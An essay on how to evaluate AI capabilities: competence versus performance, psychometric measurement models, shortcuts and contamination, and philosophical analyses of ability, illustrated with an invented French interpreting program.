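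*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities from *propensities*, or systematic tendencies to behave in certain ways. More of a capability never makes success less likely, but too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. For example, if the invented interpreter guesses too readily when it can't make out a word, it makes up drug names, and if it guesses too rarely, it leaves gaps where a sensible guess would have been right. Two versions could therefore recognise speech equally well but get different scores because one guesses more readily.

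Propensities can be easier to change than capabilities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed twelve models to be more or less risk-averse, introverted, willing to answer beyond their knowledge, or inclined to prefer red to blue. The measured propensities usually followed the instructions closely, though a few models were harder to shift. A tester who suspects that a propensity is hiding a competence can therefore start by changing the instructions.

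### Where eliciting ends and teaching begins

*Elicitation* means changing a prompt, adding tools or allowing more time to bring out what a system can already do. The tester's help can end up supplying the competence itself. Suppose the invented interpreter translates a difficult call well on one try in five. If a tester runs it 20 times and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one good translation is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%. But somebody who knows French has to pick out the good one, so that success rate belongs to the program and the tester together.

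When a model uses a tool on a test, it can be hard to tell what the tool contributes. Webb and colleagues found that language models match or beat the average person at letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence that the models lack a general competence for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run a short program. The program does some of the analogical reasoning if keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of such reasoning, but only removes an obstacle if that is a separate skill. More test results can't settle this until the two sides agree on what "analogical reasoning" covers.

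Firestone describes a case in which people shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant say "cat", but many image-recognition networks say "elephant". Researchers built a training set in which texture no longer identified the object, and networks trained on it said "cat". Firestone takes this to mean that such networks could have used shape all along, but their training had never required it. This interpretation seems too generous. Training sets a network's parameters, so the network that said "cat" was not the one that had said "elephant". The experiment shows that this type of network can learn to rely on shape, but not that the networks that said "elephant" could already do so.

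A tester can check whether the help contains enough information to explain the improvement. Lampinen's few worked examples could show a model what the task was, but they could hardly teach it English grammar, so most of the competence must already have been there. If the glossary of sailing terms improves the interpreter's handling of those terms and nothing else, it has supplied knowledge the interpreter lacked. Retraining on a hundred hours of phone calls would clearly be teaching. The cases in between differ by degree, and a tester can report what help the system had without deciding what to call it.

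### Does the distinction fit machines?

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Chomsky used the word to mean knowledge, and many people doubt that a program knows anything, but this definition avoids that issue. They also consider the objection that competence can't be separated from performance in a language model because it has no separate mental faculties, whereas nerves can spoil a student's exam only because the student's nervousness is separate from their knowledge. They reply that the cause of a failure only has to lie outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. The networks that learned modular addition meet this condition. For most abilities of large models, however, researchers don't yet know which parts explain success, so they often can't tell whether a failure comes from somewhere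 else.

The phrase "ideal conditions" creates another difficulty, because a system's defenders can always propose better conditions. Firestone admits that a more accommodating test might still show that Nim could learn language. But he argues that each obstacle a tester removes leaves fewer explanations for the failure other than a lack of competence. Whether a product has a competence depends on how it performs under the conditions its makers named in advance, even if it might do better under others.

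*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that researchers may apply a double standard, demanding near-perfect scores before they credit a network with human-like grammar while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for this habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. If there is a gap between competence and performance in both networks and people, researchers should excuse some errors by networks. If the gap is smaller in people than linguists usually assume, researchers should treat human errors as evidence about competence too.

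### From a score to a competence

A test score is evidence of competence only under an assumption about how competence produces scores. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that testers should state this assumption, and it takes several possible assumptions from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities.

The simplest, *classical test theory*, is

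φ = θ + ε

where φ is the observed score, θ is the true score and ε is random error that averages zero and is unrelated to θ. In practice, testers average the results over all the questions. Nearly every AI benchmark does this, so it treats a success on an easy question as equal to a success on a hard one. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* compares this to judging a high jumper by the share of attempts cleared. A figure of 85% says little if nobody knows how high the bar was. Knowing that the athlete can clear two metres, but no more, predicts failure at three.

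*Item response theory* takes difficulty into account. In the simplest case, with a single ability, the probability of success on item i is

P(success) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the system's ability, bᵢ is the item's difficulty and aᵢ measures how strongly success on the item depends on ability. Suppose the invented interpreter has an ability of 2 and aᵢ is 1 for every excerpt. On a newsreader of difficulty −1, it succeeds with probability σ(3), or 95%. With the same ability, it succeeds on a mumbling caller of difficulty 2 with probability σ(0), or 50%.

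Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adapt this formula to propensities by giving each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the propensity, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 midway between the limits. The researchers tested whether propensities help predict which of 360 questions a model will get right. Half the questions had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model that tried to answer them would fail. For models instructed to be neutral, predictions based on the capabilities each question required scored 0.673 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding how strongly each question invited the model to answer beyond its knowledge raised this to 0.689. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities improved predictions by 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the predictor, but made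 no reliable difference otherwise. Propensities seem to add predictive information, though the gain was small in these tests.

Other theories replace a single ability with a set of skills. In a *cognitive diagnostic model*, each skill S is 1 if the system has mastered it and 0 if not, and a quantity η records whether the system has what the item requires. For an item that involves two skills, an AND gate requires both and an OR gate requires only one:

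AND: η = S₁ × S₂

OR: η = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)

A system with the required skills (η = 1) fails with *slip* probability s, so its chance of success is 1 − s. A system without them (η = 0) succeeds with *guess* probability g.

Take an excerpt in which a caller mumbles the word "tribunal" while describing a trial. One relevant skill is recognising blurred sounds, and another is working out words from context. With a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2, the chances of success are:

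| Skills the interpreter has | If it needs both (AND) | If either is enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose a tester initially gives the program a 50% chance of having each skill, independently of the other, and the program then fails on this excerpt. Under the AND gate, the chance that it can recognise blurred sounds drops only to 36%, because the other skill might be the missing one. Under the OR gate it drops to 18%, because with either skill the program would probably have succeeded. The failure is therefore much stronger evidence against the skill under the OR gate.

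All of these theories treat leftover errors as random, which suits people better than AI systems. A model may fail whenever a question has a certain wording, and asking more questions with that wording won't average the error away. Jo and Wilson therefore add terms to the classical formula:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

In this formula, s is the effect of the wording xᵢ, r is the effect of settings h such as the randomness of the output, and g is the effect of the context c. (Here s and g do not stand for slipping and guessing.) To estimate θᵢ, a tester can reword each question many times and average the results. This works only if the effects of the rewordings cancel out, and nobody can check that against every way a person might naturally phrase the question.

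To find out how much the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, including rhyming, spotting sarcasm and recommending films. They asked each question in 20 wordings. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but item response theory separated some models that had similar averages, and it needed fewer questions. One model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category. Its ability score under item response theory was lower for sarcasm because the category questions were harder.

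Jo and Wilson's diagnosis depended on which skill model they used. In one, only weak social reasoning could explain poor film recommendations. When they used a model that added knowledge of the world as a skill and included links between skills, they attributed much of the poor performance to weak world knowledge instead, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly. The AI systems' answers were the same in both analyses. Because the researchers chose the skills themselves, the study can't show which diagnosis is right, but it does show that a skill score depends on which other skills the tester includes.

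A model's accuracy on the original wording of a task also differed from its average over the rewordings by up to 15 percentage points. On questions about causation, rewording reversed the order of two models, putting the larger one ahead. In a smaller test of GPT-4.1 and its mini version, the differences were generally smaller but didn't disappear.

### What 180 successes in 200 establish

The invented program's 180 successes just meet its makers' promise of 90%, but a buyer wants to know about French outside the test. If the excerpts are a random sample of the speech in the task set, a standard formula gives a 95% interval for the true success rate:

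( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 85% to 93%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The result is compatible with true rates above and below 90%, so the test doesn't yet show that the program meets a 90% standard. A program that succeeds 87% of the time would get 180 or more successes out of 200 in about one in eight tests.

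The whole interval would be above 90% only if the program succeeded on at least 189 of 200 excerpts. If its true success rate is 92%, the makers should expect to need about 865 excerpts to show that the rate is above 90%.

The formula also assumes that the results for different excerpts are independent. If the 200 excerpts come from 20 speakers with ten excerpts each, a program that handles one speaker's accent poorly may fail on several excerpts for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.2 between results for the same speaker, the test gives only as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 71, independent excerpts. The interval widens to between 81% and 95%. Adding excerpts from new speakers would narrow it more than adding excerpts from the same speakers.

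A small sample can still refute a claim. The program succeeded on 22 of 40 calls, which gives an interval of about 40% to 69% for its success rate, well below the 80% minimum that the makers might promise for each kind of speech. But the interval accounts only for chance in which calls were sampled, and it would be the same if the playback software had caused the failures.

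## Ruling out success for the wrong reasons

A system can pass a test reliably and still lack the competence being tested. Suppose the invented interpreter's 200 excerpts came from radio programmes whose broadcaster had published English translations, and the program's training data included those translations. The program might succeed on all 200 by recalling the translations. Testing it on 2,000 more excerpts from the same programmes would narrow the interval around its success rate but give no better evidence that it can interpret French.

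### Coincidental success

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin use their vase expert to make this point. He may be right about every vase because he has seen each one before and remembers its label. Or he may be separating battered vases from well-kept ones, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be battered. He hasn't shown in either case that he can detect forgeries.

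He may also just be lucky. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that picks every token at random, whatever the input. UNIFORM could give any answer that a language model gives. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and one of them is "57", it will begin its answer to 23 + 34 with "57" about once in 100,000 tries. Repeating the test soon reveals this kind of luck, but if the new vases come from the same collection, it won't reveal whether the expert is relying on memory or sorting the vases by condition.

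In another of their examples, a user tells a language model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it has only followed the instruction. If the user had instead asked for a random number between 50 and 60, the model might still have produced 57, again without doing any addition.

According to Harding and Sharadin, most engineers count a model as able to do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. This definition allows for competent models that fail because of a bad prompt. But it's too generous, because any model that can copy text would count as able to add if its prompts contained the answer to each sum. A definition also has to exclude coincidental successes and give testers a way to identify them.

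Whether a success counts as a coincidence depends on how general the claim of competence is. An auctioneer who handles only vases that the expert has already seen could safely employ him. Harding and Sharadin would say that he has a specific ability to detect forgeries in that job but lacks the general ability. Similarly, a museum that plays the same 40 French recordings every day would lose nothing by using a program that had memorised their translations.

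### Shortcuts and contaminated tests

A *shortcut* is a rule that gives the right answers on a test for reasons that have little to do with the competence. The best-known example in language processing comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A program could get this right by working out who paid whom, or it could use the shortcut of checking that every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

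*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested which of these BERT was doing. BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84% on MNLI, a standard collection of inference problems. In MNLI's training examples, 2,158 pairs of sentences fit the word-overlap rule and only 261 contradict it, so training would seldom have penalised a model for adopting the rule. The researchers generated thousands of new pairs, and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of them.

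BERT was nearly always right when the rule gave the right answer, but scored far below 50% when the rule gave the wrong one. It scored 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The 0% is stronger evidence of a shortcut than 50% would have been, because a model that was guessing would have been right about half the time.

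Despite this result, BERT may have been capable of using word order. Other research had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues also found that models did better on their test after training on similar examples. They mostly blame the MNLI training set, which provided too little signal for BERT to learn anything better than the shortcut.

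Memorised answers are harder to detect than shortcuts. A test is *contaminated* if its questions or answers were in the model's training data, which is a constant risk for models trained on text from the web. Harding and Sharadin cite Kıcıman and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a set of cause-and-effect problems used to test causal reasoning. A tester can look for contamination by giving a model the first part of a test item and checking whether it produces the rest. But a model that doesn't produce the rest may still have benefited from similar material, and companies often keep their training data private, so testers cannot search it.

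Better models still get some right answers for bad reasons. *DataTrace* (2026) tests AI agents that search through data for the cause of a fault, and records whether evidence supports each correct answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found the right cause 69% of the time, and about 15% of its correct answers lacked support (uncertainty range 0% to 26%). The study found no statistically significant relation between a model's accuracy and the share of its correct answers that lacked support. Even if that share stays constant, unsupported correct answers become more common as models improve. At 15%, a model that is right on 40% of problems gives an unsupported correct answer on 6% of them, and a model that is right on 80% does so on 12%.

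### Tests designed for people

An examination for human interpreters might ask candidates to define fifty legal terms. This is reasonable because a person who can define "mise en examen" can usually recognise it in a sentence. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same inference can fail for a language model.

They describe a way of understanding a concept as a function f that labels each possible example or definition as valid or invalid. The correct function is f*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, which form a set F_h together with f*. For example, somebody who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Examiners can therefore choose a small *keystone* set of questions S such that

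if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

So a person who answers all these questions correctly must understand the concept. But this holds only for functions in F_h. If a model can misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a case a "potemkin", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

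To find out how often this happens, they asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They also misclassified about 27% of examples, where guessing would get 50% wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

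All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much better ones have replaced them, so these rates aren't good estimates for current systems. It's also unclear how many of the failures were misunderstandings. A model may understand what a rhyme is and still have trouble producing one, just as a critic may know what a sonnet is and write bad ones. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than human scores on the same tasks.

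They also had models produce an example of a concept and later judge whether the example fit the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the others at editing examples, so a consistent model can still apply a concept incorrectly.

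Regardless of these rates, a good mark on a human examination is evidence of competence in a machine only if the machine wouldn't fail in ways the examiners had no reason to check for.

### What a system would do if it tried

The model that outputs 57 on request isn't trying to add, and the vase expert who relies on his memory isn't trying to detect forgeries. This suggests counting only the occasions when a system tries to do the task. The idea draws on the conditional analysis of human ability. In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) examines a simple version of this analysis, in which people are able to do something if and only if they would do it if they intended to.

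Philosophers usually decide whether such a conditional is true by considering the possible situations most like the actual one, except that the person has the intention. If the person succeeds in those situations, the conditional is true. This makes the analysis precise enough for them to construct counterexamples.

Some counterexamples show that a person can have an ability even when it is false that they would succeed if they tried. A singer who is hoarse tonight would fail if she tried to sing, but she hasn't lost her ability. In J. L. Austin's example, a skilled golfer tries to sink an easy putt and misses. One could revise the conditional to say that the person would succeed if they tried *and nothing interfered*, but endless things might interfere, and all they have in common is that they prevent success. The revised analysis would then say that people can do whatever they would do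 if nothing stopped them, which is true of almost anything.

Others show that the conditional can be true of a person who lacks the ability. A patient in a coma can't raise her arm, but in the most similar situations in which she intends to raise it, she isn't in a coma and succeeds. A brainwashed cult member would leave if he wanted to, but he may be unable to leave because the brainwashing prevents him from wanting to. Requiring that the person also be able to form the intention doesn't help much because, as Jaster points out, this is another ability that the analysis would have to explain.

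### The conditional analysis of model abilities

Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional to machines. On their *conditional analysis of model abilities*, a model M is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which the following reliably holds across the queries:

if the best explanation of M's output is that it is directed at the task, then M succeeds at the task

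The first half of the conditional replaces trying, and Harding and Sharadin call it "trying" for convenience, without claiming that a model has intentions or a will. The words "some set of background conditions" cover cases like the hoarse singer, since a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. The word "reliably" allows for occasional failures, such as a missed putt.

They judge an explanation by how well it predicts what would happen if the input were different. If a model is adding, its answer should depend on the numbers and not on how the user phrases the question. Their test of trying therefore has two parts:

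- The output changes when the tester makes a change that is relevant to the task.
- The output stays the same when the tester makes a change that is irrelevant to the task.

Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If the tester changes 23 to 24, the answer should change. If the tester instead asks for "the sum of 23 and 34", the answer should still be 57. A model instructed to output 57 fails the first test because it also answers 57 to 24 + 34. A model that picks random whole numbers from 50 to 60 will usually fail the second, since it has only a 1 in 11 chance of repeating 57. With two rewordings, its chance of answering 57 both times is 1 in 121.

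The first part of the test works only if the tester chooses changes that alter the correct answer. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 changes both numbers but not the sum, so a model that adds correctly will output 57 again.

A wrong answer can pass both parts of the test. A model that adds without carrying gives 75 for 47 + 38, instead of 85. It still gives 75 when the tester rewords the question, and it gives 76 when the tester replaces 47 with 48. Faulty addition explains these answers better than guessing does.

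Harding and Sharadin turn the analysis into a protocol with five steps:

1. Decide what the queries and success conditions are, and produce many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each set.
3. Run the model on every query and collect its outputs.
4. Apply a test of trying, chosen in advance, to each output, and throw away the outputs that fail it.
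5. Conclude that the model is able to do the task if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries where it tried. Otherwise, conclude that it isn't.

### The protocol applied to addition

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 pairs of two-digit numbers to add, all with the same prompt, and it gets 160 right, for an ordinary score of 80%. The tester then changes the numbers and the wording of each question and finds that 150 of the original outputs pass the test of trying, and that 141 of those are correct.

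| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test of trying | 141 | 9 | 150 |
| Failed the test of trying | 19 | 31 | 50 |
| All outputs | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The protocol's score is 141 out of 150, or 94%. The tester discarded 31 wrong answers, perhaps because the model copied one of the two numbers instead of adding them, and 19 correct answers that the model would also have given to a different sum or would have changed if the question had been worded differently. If 90% is reliable enough, the model can add two-digit numbers under these conditions, although it would have failed an ordinary benchmark. The usual 95% interval runs from about 89% to 97%, so the tester might want more queries before relying on that conclusion.

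Separating the rate of trying (75%) from the rate of success when trying (94%) helps explain why a prompt works. Harding and Sharadin suggest that putting a few solved examples in a prompt mainly gets a model to try the right task, while telling it to write out intermediate steps mainly makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. In the invented case, solved examples might raise the number of outputs that count as attempts from 150 to 190 and leave the success rate among them at 94%.

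To compare two models with this protocol, Harding and Sharadin would test each under the conditions in which it does best, since a prompt may suit one better than the other. The test of trying stops a tester from inflating a score with a prompt that contains the answers, because a model that copies an answer isn't trying to add.

Suppose that only 10 of the 200 outputs pass the test of trying, and all 10 are correct. The protocol's score rises to 100%, although the model has tried only 5% of the queries. Ten successes are also weak evidence of reliability. By a rule of thumb in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, if something never happens in K trials, the upper end of the 95% interval for its rate is about 3/K. With no failures in 10 trials, the failure rate could be as high as 30%, or 26% by an exact calculation.

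The 10 queries may also be unusually easy. If none of them requires carrying, the evidence supports only a claim about sums without carrying. The philosopher Ernest Sosa made a similar point in an interview by Marshall (2016), *The Virtue Epistemologists*. An archer who shoots only when the target is a foot away will hardly ever miss, but Sosa calls this "an unimpressive competence". Harding and Sharadin advise testers to be wary when a model tries only a narrow range of queries, but they don't say how many queries are enough.

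### Conditionals that hold emptily

The problem is worst when no outputs pass the test of trying. In logic, a plain "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so the conditional is true of any model that never tries to add. Harding and Sharadin introduced one such model, UNIFORM, to show why luck isn't ability. Its outputs nearly always change when the tester rewords a question, so they fail the test. Read literally, the analysis then implies that UNIFORM can add, translate and do anything else it never tries to do.

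They clearly don't intend this result, and a tester can avoid it by requiring a minimum rate of trying. The tester could also report both rates or multiply them. In the first invented case, 75% of 94% is 70.5%, the share of all queries on which the model succeeded while trying. In the case with only 10 passing outputs, the product is 5%, and for UNIFORM it is practically zero. But a low product may mean that a model is disinclined rather than unable, a distinction the conditional was supposed to capture.

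The difference matters for harmful abilities. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training usually reduces how often a model tries without changing how well it does when it tries. They point out that a little more training or a cleverly worded prompt can often undo the refusals. A regulator should therefore not treat a refusal as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

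Harding and Sharadin then consider a model whose training has worked so well that no prompt could get it to try to produce hate speech. It seems natural to say that this model has lost the ability, but it may still be true that it would produce hate speech if it tried. The model is in the same position as the patient in the coma. They mention a possible repair, which is to require that the model have some action practically available to it that would normally produce hate speech if the model tried it. An action is available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. This requirement correctly implies that the perfectly trained model lacks the ability, but it also makes ability depend partly on what the model is inclined to do.

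### Behaviour that fits more than one explanation

Passing the test of trying doesn't prove that a model is doing the task. Suppose a program adds two-digit numbers and then drops the hundreds, so it gives 57 for 23 + 34 but 18 for 57 + 61. If all the tester's sums come to less than 100, before and after every change, the program will pass. The tester can catch it only by thinking of this alternative to addition and choosing sums for which the two give different answers. McCoy and colleagues did this for BERT by writing sentences for which the word-overlap rule and real inference give different answers.

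Harding and Sharadin admit that no behavioural test could distinguish an ability to understand meaning from a sensitivity to which words occur together if the two always produced the same outputs. They suggest that testers may then have to examine and alter what happens inside the model. Testers also have much less background knowledge to rely on with a language model than they have about how people think and fail.

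### Testing a translator

Translation causes a more practical difficulty, because rewording a French sentence usually changes what its English translation should be, whereas a sum can be reworded without changing the answer. If "Le tribunal a rejeté la demande" becomes "La demande a été rejetée par le tribunal", a good translator will change "The court rejected the application" to "The application was rejected by the court". Harding and Sharadin concede that any change to the input may be relevant in translation, which leaves no irrelevant changes to make in the second part of their test.

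The difficulty is smaller for the invented interpreter, because speech can change without the words changing. A tester can have a second person read the same sentence, or add the hum of a fan, and the English should mean the same thing, so the tester has to compare meanings rather than exact words. Some changes to the French words, such as replacing "tu" with "vous", also make no difference in English, since both become "you".

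These changes can show that the program isn't responding to a particular voice or recording, but not that it has worked out what the sentence means. To test that, the tester can make minimal changes to the French that greatly change its meaning. "J'en veux plus" means "I want more" if the speaker pronounces the final "s", but in casual speech it can mean "I don't want any more" if the "s" is silent. Swapping the two nouns in "Le médecin a rappelé le patient" ("The doctor called the patient back") reverses who called whom.

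Both versions should be plausible. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that made sense in any combination, so a model couldn't succeed by guessing which event was more likely. If the second sentence said that the patient operated on the doctor, a program that translated the more likely event would get it wrong, which is useful to know. But a hospital might reasonably reply that nobody there will ever say that sentence. Harding and Sharadin would limit the changes to ones the system could encounter in use.

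The tester should count a pair as a success only if the program gets both versions right. A program that misses the difference will translate both versions the same way and get one right in each pair, so it would score 50% on the sentences and 0% on the pairs. A program that notices the difference in half of the pairs, and translates those correctly, would score 75% on the sentences, which overstates how often it notices the difference.

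Testing on new material is the best way to prevent a program from passing by memory. The makers could record conversations after they finish training the program, or ask French speakers to describe an event invented for the test. Rewording old excerpts is less reliable because nobody knows how much rewording is needed to stop the program from relying on its memory of the original. The tester also needs the minimal pairs to rule out shortcuts, since a program that always guesses the likelier meaning will do well on ordinary conversation, even when the recording is new.

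### Success that manifests competence

Sosa addresses the same problem by calling an attempt *apt* if its success manifests the competence of whoever made it. An archer may shoot well and hit the target only because one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and a second blows it back. The shot is skilful and successful, but it isn't apt, because its success doesn't manifest the archer's skill. Something similar would happen if the invented interpreter translated "Bonjour à tous" correctly, but a network fault replaced its output with audio from another customer's session that happened to be the same greeting.

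This account can apply to machines because Sosa doesn't require an aim to be intentional. He told Marshall that our perceptual systems aim to represent our surroundings accurately, but that this aim is part of their function and nobody has to intend it. An interpreting program can aim at accurate English in the same sense.

Sosa divides a complete competence into three parts. *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* (Gómez Alonso, 2021) describes them as the *seat* (the innermost competence), the *shape* (the person's overall internal condition) and the *situation* (the external circumstances). A good driver who is asleep keeps the seat but isn't in shape to drive. When awake on an icy road, the same driver has the seat and the shape but not the situation. The invented interpreter's parameters could be the seat. The interpreter would be in good shape when running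 with enough memory and an adequate chip, and in a suitable situation when the microphone works and people speak one at a time.

The division helps with the patient in the coma. If she was a famous juggler, she can still juggle in one sense but not in another. On Sosa's account, she has kept the seat but lost the shape, so she lacks the complete competence. The conditional analysis gives only one verdict. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, warn that defining an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries leaves some of the old problems unsolved. Sosa's account is of this general kind, but because it requires the right shape, it can at least explain why the juggler's remaining skill isn't enough.

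Sosa also evaluates the choice of when to try. For a hunter with one arrow left, competence includes judging when a shot is too risky to take. Her competence is narrow if she attempts only the easiest shots and unreliable if she attempts hopeless ones. The protocol discards the queries that a model doesn't try, but on Sosa's account they are evidence too. An interpreter that says "inaudible" shows good judgement when a drug name is lost in noise, but not when it says so after every second sentence.

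For a tester, the weakness of Sosa's definition is that it doesn't come with an experiment for telling whether a success "manifests" a competence. The perturbation test can supply some evidence, because a success that disappears when the tester changes something irrelevant probably didn't come from the competence.

Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, offers a more definite condition. Saying that someone is able to do something presupposes that, if they do it, some state of theirs is causally sufficient for it in suitable circumstances. When an expert throws a dart, her intention to throw is enough to produce a hit, as long as no one pushes her and the wind doesn't blow. A beginner who hits the bull's eye was lucky, because a beginner's intention isn't enough. The condition doesn't require an agent, and Santorio applies it to steel that is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons.

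This rules out UNIFORM, since nothing about it is sufficient for it to answer 57. It doesn't rule out the program that has memorised 200 translations, because the stored translations are causally sufficient for its success on those excerpts, just as the expert's skill is sufficient for hers. To tell a memoriser from an interpreter, we have to know how the program turns a French sentence into an English one, as well as that the cause of its success lies inside it.

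## Analysing a capacity into simpler capacities

The usual way to explain how a program turns French into English is functional analysis, which breaks a capacity down into simpler ones. The philosopher Robert Cummins set out an influential version of it in *Functional Analysis* (1975).

Cummins contrasts functional analysis with a more direct kind of explanation, which he calls *subsumption* because it brings the behaviour under a general law. For example, water pushes up on a submerged object with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces, so an object that weighs less than that water rises when released. Subsumption won't work for the invented interpreter, since no law of nature connects French sounds to English ones.

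An assembly line can make its product because each worker and machine can do its own task, and because doing those tasks in a certain order results in the product. A worker may also be able to whistle, but whistling isn't the worker's function on the line because it doesn't help explain how the line makes its product. Cummins defines a part's function as whatever capacity of the part helps explain a capacity of the larger system. Hearts both pump and make noise, and pumping is their function because it helps explain how blood carries food and oxygen. This definition is useful for neural networks because it doesn't refer to a designer's intentions, and the parts of a network acquire most of their functions in training without anyone assigning them.

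A functional analysis names a capacity, lists simpler ones, and states how they must be organised so that exercising them amounts to exercising the whole. Here is one for a small part of the invented interpreter's work:

1. The capacity is to give the English for any spoken French number from 0 to 99.
2. The simpler capacities are to recognise each of 22 French number words, recall its value, add, multiply, and name a total in English.
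3. The organisation is a rule for combining the values from left to right. If "quatre" (4) comes directly before "vingt" (20), multiply them. Otherwise, add.

For "quatre-vingt-dix-sept", literally "four-twenty-ten-seven", the rule gives 4 × 20 + 10 + 7, or 97. The third step is essential because the same two words are added in "vingt-quatre" (24) but multiplied in "quatre-vingts" (80). A program that recognised both words and could add and multiply would still fail if it didn't know when to do each.

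### What makes an analysis worth having

It's easy to produce a useless analysis. One could say that the interpreter can translate numbers up to 99 because it can translate those below 50 and those from 50 up. This is true, but it explains almost nothing about how the interpreter translates numbers.

Cummins gives three criteria for a worthwhile analysis: the simpler capacities should be much less sophisticated than the whole, they should differ from it in kind, and their organisation should be complex. The split at 50 meets none of these criteria. The analysis by number words does better because adding is simpler than translating and is a different kind of activity, though a single rule for combining values is not very complex.

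Cummins gives the noise of the circulatory system as an example of a poor analysis. Every part makes a sound, and together these sounds make up the noise of the whole. The heart's beat explains why the noise throbs. But the parts make noise just as the whole does, and their organisation contributes little, so there is hardly any point in calling noise-making the heart's function.

The three marks are linked, since it takes more organisation to get a sophisticated capacity out of very simple ones. They also help to explain why a person and a machine might solve a problem in the same way despite being made of different materials, because the materials matter less when organisation explains most of a capacity. A bell and a synthesizer can make similar sounds, but organisation explains little about the bell, so the two need different explanations. Cummins accepts that the marks are matters of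 degree, with no sharp line between good analyses and pointless ones.

### Where the analysis stops

Explaining one capacity by others leaves those others to be explained, which is a problem if one of them is the capacity we started with. On one bad theory of vision, the eyes project a picture inside the head and something in there looks at it. This inner viewer, which philosophers call a *homunculus*, or "little man", must itself be able to see. If it does so by looking at a picture of its own, it needs another viewer inside it, and so on for ever. An analysis of the interpreter that included a component for "understanding the French" would have the same fault.

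The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, recalls the reply he defended in the 1970s, which replaces the little man in the head with a committee. Each member is less clever than the whole committee and is itself made up of a committee of even less clever members. Eventually the members' tasks are no harder than picking the larger of two numbers, which a simple machine can do. Dennett later came to see the brain's parts as competing rather than cooperating, but the regress still ends as long as the parts keep getting simpler.

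Nizami argues in *Reductionism ad absurdum* that Dennett did not get rid of the homunculus, because a homunculus needs a brain to coordinate its abilities, and that brain would need a homunculus too. But coordination doesn't require an intelligent agent. A conveyor belt coordinates the stations of an assembly line without knowing anything about the product. Nizami's point is better as a warning to neuroscientists, who infer what signals from nerve cells represent and can easily forget that the brain contains no scientist to interpret them.

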